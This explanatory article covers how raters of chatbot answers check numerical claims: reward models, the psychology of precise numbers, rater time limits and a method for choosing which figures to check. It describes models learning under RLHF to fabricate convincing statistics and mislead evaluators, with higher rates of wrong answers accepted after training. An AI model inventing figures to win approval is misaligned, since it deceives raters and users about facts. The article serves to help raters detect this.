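# How raters check numerical claims they cannot easily verify, and how to discount unsupported figures

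## How ratings become rewards, and why a precise number can earn approval

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. After the initial training on existing text, developers collect judgments of the model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what the judges liked. A person who grades or compares answers for this purpose is a rater, and an AI system that does the same job is an AI rater.

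Answers to practical questions often contain numerical claims, which are statements whose truth depends on a stated quantity such as a count, percentage, price, date or measurement. A rater with a few minutes per answer may be unable to confirm these claims but still has to give a verdict, which is used in training along with all the others.

### From a rating to a reward

The reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. Developers commonly build it from comparisons. The model writes two answers to one question, a rater picks the better one, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

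P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores so that these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. The reward model may contain much factual knowledge, but fitting uses it only to the extent that truth helps predict what raters chose.

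An AI rater can replace the human one. The developer gives it the question, the answers and written instructions, and it returns a preference or a score, which can train a reward model or serve as the reward directly. Without a search tool, it can judge a figure only from what it learned in training, and like human raters, AI raters tend to favor specific detail.

The other common source of rewards is a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points attached. One criterion might be "identifies the main cost of missed appointments" (3 points) and another "gives quantitative evidence" (2 points). The rater marks each as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of points earned. An invented percentage meets the criterion for quantitative evidence as well as a real one does, so it earns the same reward unless another criterion requires the response to say where the number came from.

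A little algebra shows what unchecked figures do to any of these rewards. Suppose that a figure the rater accepts adds *a* to the reward, compared with leaving the figure out, and that a figure the rater rejects takes away *p*. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of wrong numbers that raters accept, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of correct numbers that raters reject or penalise. Then, on average:

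- a wrong figure gains m·a − (1 − m)·p
- a correct figure gains (1 − f)·a − f·p

Supplying a wrong figure therefore raises the expected reward whenever the miss rate m is greater than p/(a + p). This threshold is one half when the penalty equals the bonus, and three quarters when the penalty is three times the bonus. The expected reward for a correct figure exceeds that for a wrong one by (1 − f − m)(a + p). If a rater accepts everything, m = 1 and f = 0, so the difference is zero. Training then pushes the model to supply figures whether or not they are correct. Since a plausible figure is easier to produce than a correct one, the model will tend to supply plausible ones.

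This is a simplification, because real rewards also depend on the rest of the answer, and developers also train models with automatic checks that don't involve raters. Still, the argument holds even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, as long as both kinds of figure earn the same reward.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this mechanism. Each of 76,977 participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. The researchers trained some models further to make them more persuasive, in part by reward modelling, and used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), this training raised persuasiveness by up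 to 51%. The most persuasive systems made many checkable claims, which accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models, but greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The experiment measured changes in political opinion rather than raters' approval, and checkable claims need not contain numbers, but the results are in the direction the algebra predicts for a reward that tracks how convincing an answer is.

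### Four kinds of number a rater cannot verify

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a clinic manager asks a chatbot whether appointment reminders are worth paying for, and the answer includes this passage (every figure in it is made up):

> Missed appointments cost a typical clinic $148,720 a year. Of 250 patients, 46 (18.4%) fail to attend. Reminders cut this cost by 37.2%, saving $61,300.

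A number is unverifiable, in the sense that matters for rating, when the rater cannot confirm it within the time, tools and data allowed. Somebody else might manage it easily. Such numbers fall into four kinds:

- **Slow lookups.** The figure exists in public, but finding it takes longer than the task allows. If the 37.2% came from a published trial of reminders, a rater with an hour and a library could confirm it. A rater with four minutes could not.
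- **Private data.** The count of 46 patients out of 250 could come from one clinic's booking system. The clinic's staff could confirm it in a moment, and an outside rater never could.
- **Unmeasured quantities.** Perhaps nobody has ever worked out the yearly cost to a "typical clinic". That would take an agreed definition of a typical clinic and cost records from many of them.
- **Estimates and forecasts.** If the $61,300 refers to next year's saving, no record of it can exist yet. A rater can examine only the method and the assumptions.

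More time helps the rater only when the figure is slow to look up. If the figure comes from private data, the rater can at least ask whose records they are. If nobody has measured the quantity, the precise digits are a reason for suspicion, because no evidence could have produced them. A forecast may be reasonable if it comes with a range and a method. But the wording of an answer often doesn't show which kind of figure it is. The 37.2% in the passage above could be a trial result, one clinic's before-and-after comparison or a guess about the future, and a rater reading the passage cannot tell which.

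### Accuracy, numerical precision and false precision

Accuracy is how close a number is to the truth, and numerical precision is how finely it is stated. If 19% of patients miss appointments, "37.2%" is more precise than "about a fifth" but far less accurate.

A number rounded to the nearest unit u stands for any value within half a unit on either side. Read literally, some of the claims in the clinic answer are remarkably precise.

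| Figure | Last digit stated | Range implied by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $148,720 | tens of dollars | $148,715 to $148,725 |
| 18.4% | tenths of a point | 18.35% to 18.45% |
| 37.2% | tenths of a point | 37.15% to 37.25% |
| $61,300 | hundreds of dollars | $61,250 to $61,350 |

Zeros at the end of a number make its precision less certain. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein point out in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022) that 5,000 could be rounded to the nearest thousand, hundred or ten. The $61,300 might be exact to the dollar, though few readers would take it that way.

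False precision is stating a number more finely than the evidence behind it allows. Whether a figure is falsely precise depends on what it describes. If 18.4% describes 250 particular patients, it is simply 46 divided by 250, but it is much too fine as an estimate for patients in general. One more missed appointment would have made it 18.8%. Even if the 250 were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a 95% range of about 14% to 23%. Nguyen and colleagues cite several scientific style guides, including the American Psychological Association's, that try to prevent false precision by recommending two or three significant digits.

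Listeners read a range into a number, though they do not apply the rounding rule literally. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The same length of time sounded more certain in smaller units, as the window between the dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

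Roundness is a similar signal. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, people treat multiples of five as approximate, so reporting 52 as 50 is usually acceptable, but reporting 50 as 52 can mislead. Even an honest speaker can feel pressure to add false digits. Nguyen and colleagues retell the story of the expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002 so that nobody would think it had rounded. A commenter in the online discussion *Confidence confusion* describes the dilemma: someone whose best estimate is 31.5%, give or take a few points, can say 31.5% and mislead people about their confidence, or say 30% and mislead them about the estimate.

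Readers often prefer a narrower estimate even when it is wrong. In an experiment by Yaniv and Foster that Zhang and Schwarz describe, the true value was $22.5 billion, and 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–$20 billion", which misses it, to "$20–40 billion", which contains it. This is awkward for a rating system because the participants valued the informative estimate above the correct one, rather than failing to check the answer.

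### Experiments on precise and round numbers

Any kind of number may make a claim seem more credible. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a fact-checking competition, uses the term "Numeric-Truth Effect" for the false sense of credibility that numbers create. The psychological experiments below mostly test the narrower question of whether a precise number seems more credible than a round one.

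Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer ran two of the most direct tests, both described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers read answers to geography questions, some precise (20.85 miles) and some rounded (21 miles), and judged how confident the people who gave them had been. They judged the people who gave more precise answers to be more confident. In the second, players in a price-guessing game heard suggestions such as $60 or $63 from audience members and chose whose advice to take. The players, 163 of them according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, preferred advisers who gave more precise figures.

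Raters have some reason to prefer precise numbers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates people gave under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them were more confident. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* reports that experts are more likely to use numbers when they want to convey the truth, and words when they want to push an audience in one direction. People may also feel uncomfortable stating a false number. So readers have learned to treat precision as a sign of accuracy, which works tolerably well when the numbers come from people. But a language model can add a decimal place whether or not anything supports it, and if training rewards decimal places, precision stops being a useful sign of accuracy in the answers that raters grade.

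The standard explanation of why precision persuades comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as the listener needs and the speaker's knowledge warrants. On that view, listeners infer from a precise number that the speaker has grounds for it, so precision should stop persuading them when they doubt the speaker. In their 2012 experiments, Zhang and Schwarz found that the effect vanished when the speaker seemed untrustworthy or seemed to lack the relevant knowledge.

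A year later the same pair tested whether precision matters when no speaker is involved. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $29.75 or $30. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed a cost $4.70 below the precise price on average, but $8.20 below the round one. The precise price had a stronger anchoring effect, meaning that it held estimates closer to it. Other participants watched a computer program, which was not trying to communicate anything, apparently calculate the average price at three shops. Their guesses averaged $8.10 below the precise price and $7.60 below the round one, which was not a reliable difference.

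The effect of precision also depended on how relevant the figure was to the guess. In a second study, the researchers told people that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league had a shooting percentage of either 50.2% or 50%. People then guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. For a player ranked 108th, the extra digit made no reliable difference.

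Expertise can reverse the effect. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, noted that all 49 earlier studies had found that more precise numbers had more influence, but that nearly all the participants had been amateurs. They ran five experiments with 1,320 people. In the first, 223 estate agents and 230 people from other trades read a detailed listing for a house, with an asking price that ranged in precision from €980,000 to €978,781.63, and stated the most they would pay. The amateurs tended to offer more with each added digit. The agents' offers rose at first and then fell, with the fitted curve peaking at about five digits, because very precise prices made the seller look incompetent to them. The penalty disappeared when the seller gave a reason that made the precision seem competent.

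The agents' behaviour is somewhat reassuring, since a rater who knows clinic finances may well find $148,720 ridiculous for a "typical" clinic. But few raters are experts on every question they grade, and the finding about reasons suggests that an answer might recover the lost credit by adding a plausible sentence about its method, even if that method never existed. Both points are extrapolations, because nobody in these experiments was rating chatbot answers.

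Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020), a preregistered study with 195 participants, found that people took more notice of advice as it became more precise. The relationship was not strong, and the study found no backfiring. *Consumers prefer round numbers even when the specific number is better news* (2020), which describes Gaurav Jain's research, suggests that people would probably judge a vaccine that is "91.27% effective" to be less effective than one that is "90%" effective. Jain studied how good the thing described seemed rather than how believable the number was, so the result does not contradict the geography experiment, but it does mean that extra digits can make what a writer describes seem worse.

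Precise numbers can also be harder to remember. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,300 people short news extracts with numbers in either precise form (41,282 applicants) or round form (40,000), then asked them to recall the figures. Readers of the round numbers were more than 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, even though they were at a disadvantage because an answer had to fall within 10% of the precise value. A rater who approves of $148,720 may be rewarding a number that the user will remember less well than "about $150,000".

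How people interpret a number also depends on who says it. In *Imprecise personae*, a picture-selection study of spoken prices, people interpreted the same number more exactly when it came from a "nerdy" speaker than from a "chill" one. *Context, precision, and social perception* found that the impression a speaker makes by saying "forty-nine minutes" instead of "around fifty" depends on the setting. A single rule about precision therefore probably doesn't hold for every question a rater sees.

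### Numbers that come from chatbots

A chatbot fits neither side of the DVD experiment well. It is an automatic procedure, like the price calculator, but it answers the user's question in sentences and appears to choose its words for a reader. Its decimals should gain extra credibility only if people treat it as a conversational partner rather than a calculator.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate statements before and after seeing an AI response. Detailed responses contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics; sparse ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Detailed responses changed beliefs more, especially when the tone was moderately confident. But they had more citations and facts as well as more statistics, so the experiment cannot isolate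 the effect of the numbers. In the fact-checking half, the AI was also always right, so being persuaded by it helped participants, whose accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

People also like chatbots to express confidence as a number. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators for chatbots, found that most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low", and regarded them as more "exact". One participant particularly wanted a percentage for a question about a drug. Participants said that high confidence in a wrong answer would badly damage their trust, but this can happen only if someone discovers the error.

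*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that feedback makes a large difference to whether people follow a wrong AI adviser. Participants discussed two-choice reasoning questions with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, 83% to 65%, which counts against the idea that people discount whatever a machine tells them. The questions covered physics, logic, probability and general facts, so the experiments do not specifically measure belief in stated figures. But a rater who never learns which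 accepted figures were wrong is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

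## Whether raters check figures, and how often wrong ones pass

How much a model is rewarded in training for inventing a figure depends heavily on how often raters miss the error. That depends on how much time raters have, what their instructions ask for and whether they know the subject. Most of the available detail on these conditions comes from leaked guidelines and from contractors who spoke to journalists, often anonymously. Unhappy workers are probably more likely to talk, so their complaints may not be typical, but a written deadline or rule is harder to dismiss.

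### Time limits and instructions at Google

The best-known early account of raters' work on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, is *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which drew on internal documents and the accounts of six contract workers. Their employers, which included Appen and Accenture, paid as little as $14 an hour. Raters could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on topics ranging from medication doses to state laws, in which they had no particular expertise. At that pace, a rater checking the four figures that matter in the invented clinic answer above would have 45 seconds for each, if they read nothing else.

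Google's instructions also required little checking. Raters judged helpfulness on six points, including specificity, freshness and coherence, and for this Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." They also had to look for misleading content, but only using what they already knew or a "quick web search".

One worked example in the guidelines was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google classed the error as verifiable but minor in the context of the question. That is defensible for a single answer, since the person asking probably doesn't care about the year, but it is more worrying as a rule for a reward because it shrinks the penalty *p* even when the rater catches the mistake. If the penalty is near zero and specific detail earns some credit, a wrong figure raises the expected reward at almost any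 miss rate. Specificity was one of the six points. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that such leniency could make it look even more as though chatbots' details were correct when they were not.

Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It also denied one rater's claim that an automatic system flagged raters for exceeding their time targets.

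These accounts describe 2023. By 2025 some Google raters had more time per task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, one of Google's main rating contractors. One rater started with 30 minutes per task, but about six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If writing up the rating takes another three, ten remain for checking, which is enough to look up a few publicly available figures but hardly enough to find a number in the tables of a scientific paper.

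Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had ten minutes per task, but much of her work was moderating violent and sexual material, so her time limit is weaker evidence about fact-checking. A third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first assured that quality mattered more than speed. Her managers soon asked why she had spent an hour on a task, and after two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done", meaning the number of completed tasks.

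*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, suggests that more than a few workers share these complaints. It covers a survey of 160 US data workers and long interviews with 15 of them or their peers. More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Not all respondents rated chatbot answers, and a union campaigning on working conditions is not a neutral surveyor. The finding is still relevant here because the question was about accuracy rather than comfort.

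### Raters outside their expertise

A rater who knows a subject can reject an absurd figure without looking anything up. Under the old instructions for Gemini, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes the case of a contractor with no scientific background who receives a niche question about cardiology.

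In December 2024 Google withdrew that option. Android Authority quotes the new rule, which told contractors to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. A developer could respond to such a note by giving the rating less weight or sending the answer to a specialist. If the developer does neither, an opinion on the style of a cardiology answer can end up counting as approval of its dosages.

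The better-paid "super raters" had the same difficulty. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that they earned $20 or more an hour and usually had a master's degree or doctorate. But a doctorate covers one subject, and one super rater told the *Guardian* that he received several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. He had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy, though he said he had "no knowledge" of these subjects. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

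A second rater might catch what the first one missed. At GlobalLogic, other raters graded the same cases, and when their ratings differed, they met to reach consensus. One worker said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing the rating. Casilli, a sociologist also interviewed by the *Guardian*, said that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

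The cost of this is easy to calculate. Suppose that each rater independently misses a wrong figure with probability m. Both miss it with probability m², and exactly one misses it with probability 2m(1 − m). If the more forceful rater always prevails, and is no likelier than the other to be right, the wrong figure survives half of those disagreements. The pair's miss rate is then:

m² + m(1 − m) = m

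Adding the second rater has not lowered the miss rate. If the rater who caught the error always prevailed, the miss rate would be m², so 50% would fall to 25%. Agreement after a meeting is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the number, unless the raters had to show each other what they found.

### Whether these ratings reach the model

Google disputes that its contractors' ratings shape its models. In 2023 it told Alba that the ratings did not directly affect the models' output and were far from its only way of promoting accuracy. In 2025 it told the *Guardian* that the ratings were one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

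If so, these ratings measure Google's systems but don't serve as a reward, so a high miss rate has no immediate effect on training. It can still affect training more slowly, because when raters accept invented figures, a version of the model that invents them scores as well as one that doesn't, and the company loses a reason to prefer the version that doesn't.

There may also be an indirect route into training. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relays a WIRED report, based on internal documents, that GlobalLogic seemed to be using its human raters to train a Google system that could rate responses automatically. An AI rater that learned from people who let wrong figures through would probably let them through too. The documents, as reported, do not show whether Google uses that system to produce rewards. The statement about direct effects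 could be true either way.

### Practice at other companies

OpenAI also uses contractors, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of them read real conversations with ChatGPT. For each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. In one guide, the criteria for an excellent response include "helpful and accurate assistance" and a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Contractors must do any checking of figures in the last step, while also judging everything else about the responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too.

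*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes rules across several OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors may not use AI for their work, which presumably stops them from asking a chatbot whether a figure is right. Other contractors review their work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. GlobalLogic's managers, by contrast, complained about slow work. Checking for very fast work should discourage raters from skipping the task altogether, but a rater can still spend ten minutes on an answer without looking up a number.

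Some raters do not try to choose the better response. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, though one account cannot show how common this is. A rater who accepts or rejects figures by tossing a coin has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of one half, so correct figures get no higher ratings on average than wrong ones. If a tenth of all ratings are random in this way, the average rating gap between correct and wrong figures shrinks by a tenth, and deliberate sabotage shrinks it further.

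Some raters have more time. Nieman Lab describes the work of Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rates chatbot responses for Scale AI's Outlier platform. She mostly works in 30-minute blocks, applying a rubric to real, anonymised chat histories. A journalist with half an hour is much more likely to catch a wrong percentage than a generalist with three minutes, but how many figures she checks depends on the length of the chat and whether the rubric gives her a reason to look.

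### How often people look at a citation

Accounts of deadlines show how much checking is possible, but not how much people do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded one form of checking in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 supplied the answers, which were cut to three sentences at most. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw relevant web pages as citations, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

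Participants checked citations in 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Participants did not have to open the page or find the relevant sentence, and some of the mouse movements may have been accidental, so 9.77% is a generous estimate of how often they used the citations to verify an answer. However, the measure would miss someone who looked up the answer in another browser tab.

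Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 114 never checked one. The other 83 checked citations in about 2.3 answers each, on average. Participants who saw five citations were more likely to check than those who saw one.

Ding and colleagues report that citations made people trust answers more, even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations seem to have raised trust only when participants didn't check them. When participants had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference well within chance.

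Participants who checked also tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust by exposing bad answers, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits their theory that trusting something means not monitoring it.

Even the relevant citations might not have contained the figures in the answer. The researchers obtained them by putting the finished answer into a search engine and taking the top results. The pages were about the right subject, but the chatbot had not used them to write the answer. A participant would therefore have learned little about a number from seeing a sensible web address.

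None of this measures the behaviour of paid raters. Ding's participants chose their own questions, so they may often have known the answer or had a personal interest in it. Nobody told them to verify anything, and their $2 payment did not depend on being right. They spent a median of 17 minutes on the whole study, including a final survey, which leaves less than two minutes per question. A rater whose guidelines include factuality and groundedness, meaning whether the answer cites accurate sources, has more reason to click through to the sources, but may also have hundreds of answers to get through on topics that don't interest them. The study also covered questions of every kind, not just numerical claims.

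### How often wrong answers pass

The most useful error rates come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns ratings into rewards. The experiment compared raters' judgments of a model before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.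 Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the votes of ordinary users comparing chatbot answers. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

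The key measure is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. It is the whole-answer equivalent of the miss rate.

| Task and source of the reward | Time allowed | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on chatbot answers | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
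| Programming, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's main increases, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the rates rose by about 60%. Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models barely improved at the tasks.

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so a person guessing at random would accept half of the wrong ones. The raters did slightly better than that before the model was trained and considerably worse afterward. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which kept the comparison fair but probably selected harder questions than a rater would usually meet.

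The reading group used its full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the change. The change was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, making more errors after the training. When the researchers instead trained models with a reward for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward.

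The earlier calculation treated the rate at which raters miss wrong answers as fixed, but training raised it in this experiment. In both versions of the reading task, it rose above 50%, the point beyond which inventing a figure raises the expected reward if the bonus and penalty are equal. A penalty that was large enough when a team set it may therefore be too small after a few more rounds of training.

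Most of the errors were wrong answers from the reading model and faulty code from the programming model, and did not involve numbers. But fabricating evidence was one of the ways the trained reading model persuaded raters, and one example involves statistics. The question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the model supported the wrong answer with fabricated economic figures. The rater agreed, commenting, "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." One of the figures was a gain to Australia of $25.8 million a year, "or 0.03 percent" of GDP. Those two numbers imply an economy of $86 billion, when Australia's was more than ten times that size. A suspicious rater with a calculator could have found the contradiction without consulting a source.

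The untrained model also fabricated evidence, but its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, which made them easier to reject. Training made the fabrications more convincing. An isolated number is perhaps the easiest kind of evidence to make convincing, since 37.2% sounds as plausible as 27.3%.

It is uncertain how far the results carry over. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters gave only an overall verdict on correctness. A rater who had to mark each claim separately might do better. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

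### Noticing wrong numbers in the news

Research on newspaper readers deals with numbers more directly, although the readers are not grading anything for training. In Appelman's experiment, *Numbers in News Articles*, 300 people read online news articles that differed in whether they contained numbers and mathematical errors. Several readers struggled to recall or recognise the numbers or errors afterwards. Their ratings depended more on what they thought they saw than on what the articles contained. Readers who thought they saw numbers rated the content more highly, whether or not there were any, and readers who thought they saw errors rated both the content and its source lower.

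A rater may miss a wrong number because they never take it in, which fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that people remember precise figures poorly. They may also give an answer credit merely because it seems full of numbers. False alarms are a risk too, since a reader who imagines an error will mark down a sound article. Appelman's results do not include a miss rate for raters told to look for errors, who should notice more than people reading the news.

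Gondwe, Rowe and Some compared news audiences in the United States, Zambia and Tanzania. They found that numbers generally made stories less appealing, but that people with a weaker grasp of numbers and probability seemed to trust stories with numbers more than highly numerate people did. If the same holds for raters, those least able to judge a statistic may trust it most, so it would help a rating team to know how numerate its members are.

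People can get better at noticing wrong figures. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* describes three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, some of whom saw a measurement next to a short comparison that used ratios, ranks or changes of unit to make the quantity easier to grasp. The comparisons substantially improved people's ability to detect measurements that the researchers had altered. This suggests that readers miss at least some wrong figures because a bare number means nothing to them.

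### What miss rate to assume

None of these studies isolates wrong numbers in preference ratings, where a rater compares two answers and one contains a false figure. Any estimate for that situation has to be indirect. It helps to divide the miss rate into parts. Let *c* be the share of wrong figures that a rater checks, *d* the share of those that the check exposes, and *k* the share of unchecked wrong figures that the rater rejects anyway, from knowledge or suspicion. Then:

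m = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − k)

Suppose a hurried rater checks a tenth of the figures, as Ding's participants did with citations, and that a check exposes 80% of errors. If the rater also rejects on sight a tenth of the wrong figures left unchecked, 83% of wrong figures pass. A better-placed rater who checks half of the figures equally well, and rejects on sight 30% of the wrong ones left unchecked, misses 45%. These inputs are guesses, apart from the first tenth, which comes from a different task. Even so, they show that raters have to check fairly often before the miss rate falls below one half.

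Wen's results, from 30% to 70%, overlap with this range but cover errors in general. Google DeepMind's unassisted raters, who spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence, judged 75.1% correctly, but that figure combines missed errors with false alarms. Wrong numbers could be easier to catch than other errors, because a public figure is either in the source or not. They could also be harder to catch, because they rarely look wrong and the rest of the sentence doesn't have to change to fit them.

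A reasonable working assumption is that raters under time pressure, with no special instructions, miss between 30% and 80% of plausible wrong figures. The upper half of that range seems more likely when lookups are slow. For private data such as the clinic's 46 patients, *d* is close to zero whatever the time limit, unless the rater withholds credit when they find no support. The range is too wide for setting a penalty, because the penalty that just cancels the bonus is less than half the bonus at a 30% miss rate and four times the bonus at 80%. A team can narrow the range by planting wrong numbers in its own rating tasks and counting how many pass.

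## Choosing which numbers to check, and quick checks that need no source

The figures in a single answer differ widely in how much depends on them and how long they take to verify, so a rater who lacks time to check them all can choose the ones most worth checking. Some checks need only a calculator, so they work even on private data and forecasts, which a rater could not look up.

### Five minutes and eight figures

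Suppose the invented clinic answer contains two more figures, for a total of eight: a phone reminder service costs $38,000 a year, and clinics began sending text reminders in 2003. The rater has five minutes and spends the first minute listing the figures and marking the ones the advice depends on.

One way to find the figures that matter most is to imagine each one doubled or halved. If the saving were half of $61,300, it would no longer cover the $38,000 fee, and the advice would change. An error of a few years in the date would not affect the advice. In *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, Smink (2026) builds a similar step into an automatic checker, in which an AI judge weights each statistic by its influence on the final answer.

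The rater then makes three more guesses about each figure. Let *w* be the harm a wrong figure would do, from 0 to 10, *q* the chance that it is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would expose the error, and *t* the minutes the check takes. Then:

expected benefit per minute = w × q × d / t

| Figure | Check | w | q | d | t | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $61,300 saving | Recompute from the other figures | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
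| $148,720 cost | Compare with a familiar quantity | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 18.4% | Divide 46 by 250 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| $38,000 fee | Look up a supplier's price | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 37.2% cut | Search for a trial | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2003 | Look up the date | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 46 and 250 | None possible from outside the clinic | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0 |

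The rater works down the table and finishes the first four checks in 2 minutes 45 seconds. Searching for a trial would now exceed the four-minute limit, so the rater looks up the date instead, for a total expected benefit of about 4.7. Skipping the fee and the date to search for the trial takes the same time and yields about 5.0. Ranking by benefit per minute is therefore a good rule until time is nearly up, when one long check on an important figure can bring more benefit than two short ones.

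All these inputs are guesses, so a rater would do better to label each one high, medium or low than to multiply decimals. The table illustrates ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, not a protocol with a measured effect on the miss rate.

The rater should also change the order as results come in. If the saving contradicts the other figures, the rater has reason to raise *q* for everything else in the answer. The figure of 46 patients is last only because the rater has no realistic way to check it, and that is no reason to give it credit.

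### Recomputing the figures

Dividing 46 by 250 gives 18.4%, so that part of the answer is consistent. The saving is inconsistent, because 37.2% of $148,720 is about $55,300, not the $61,300 in the answer.

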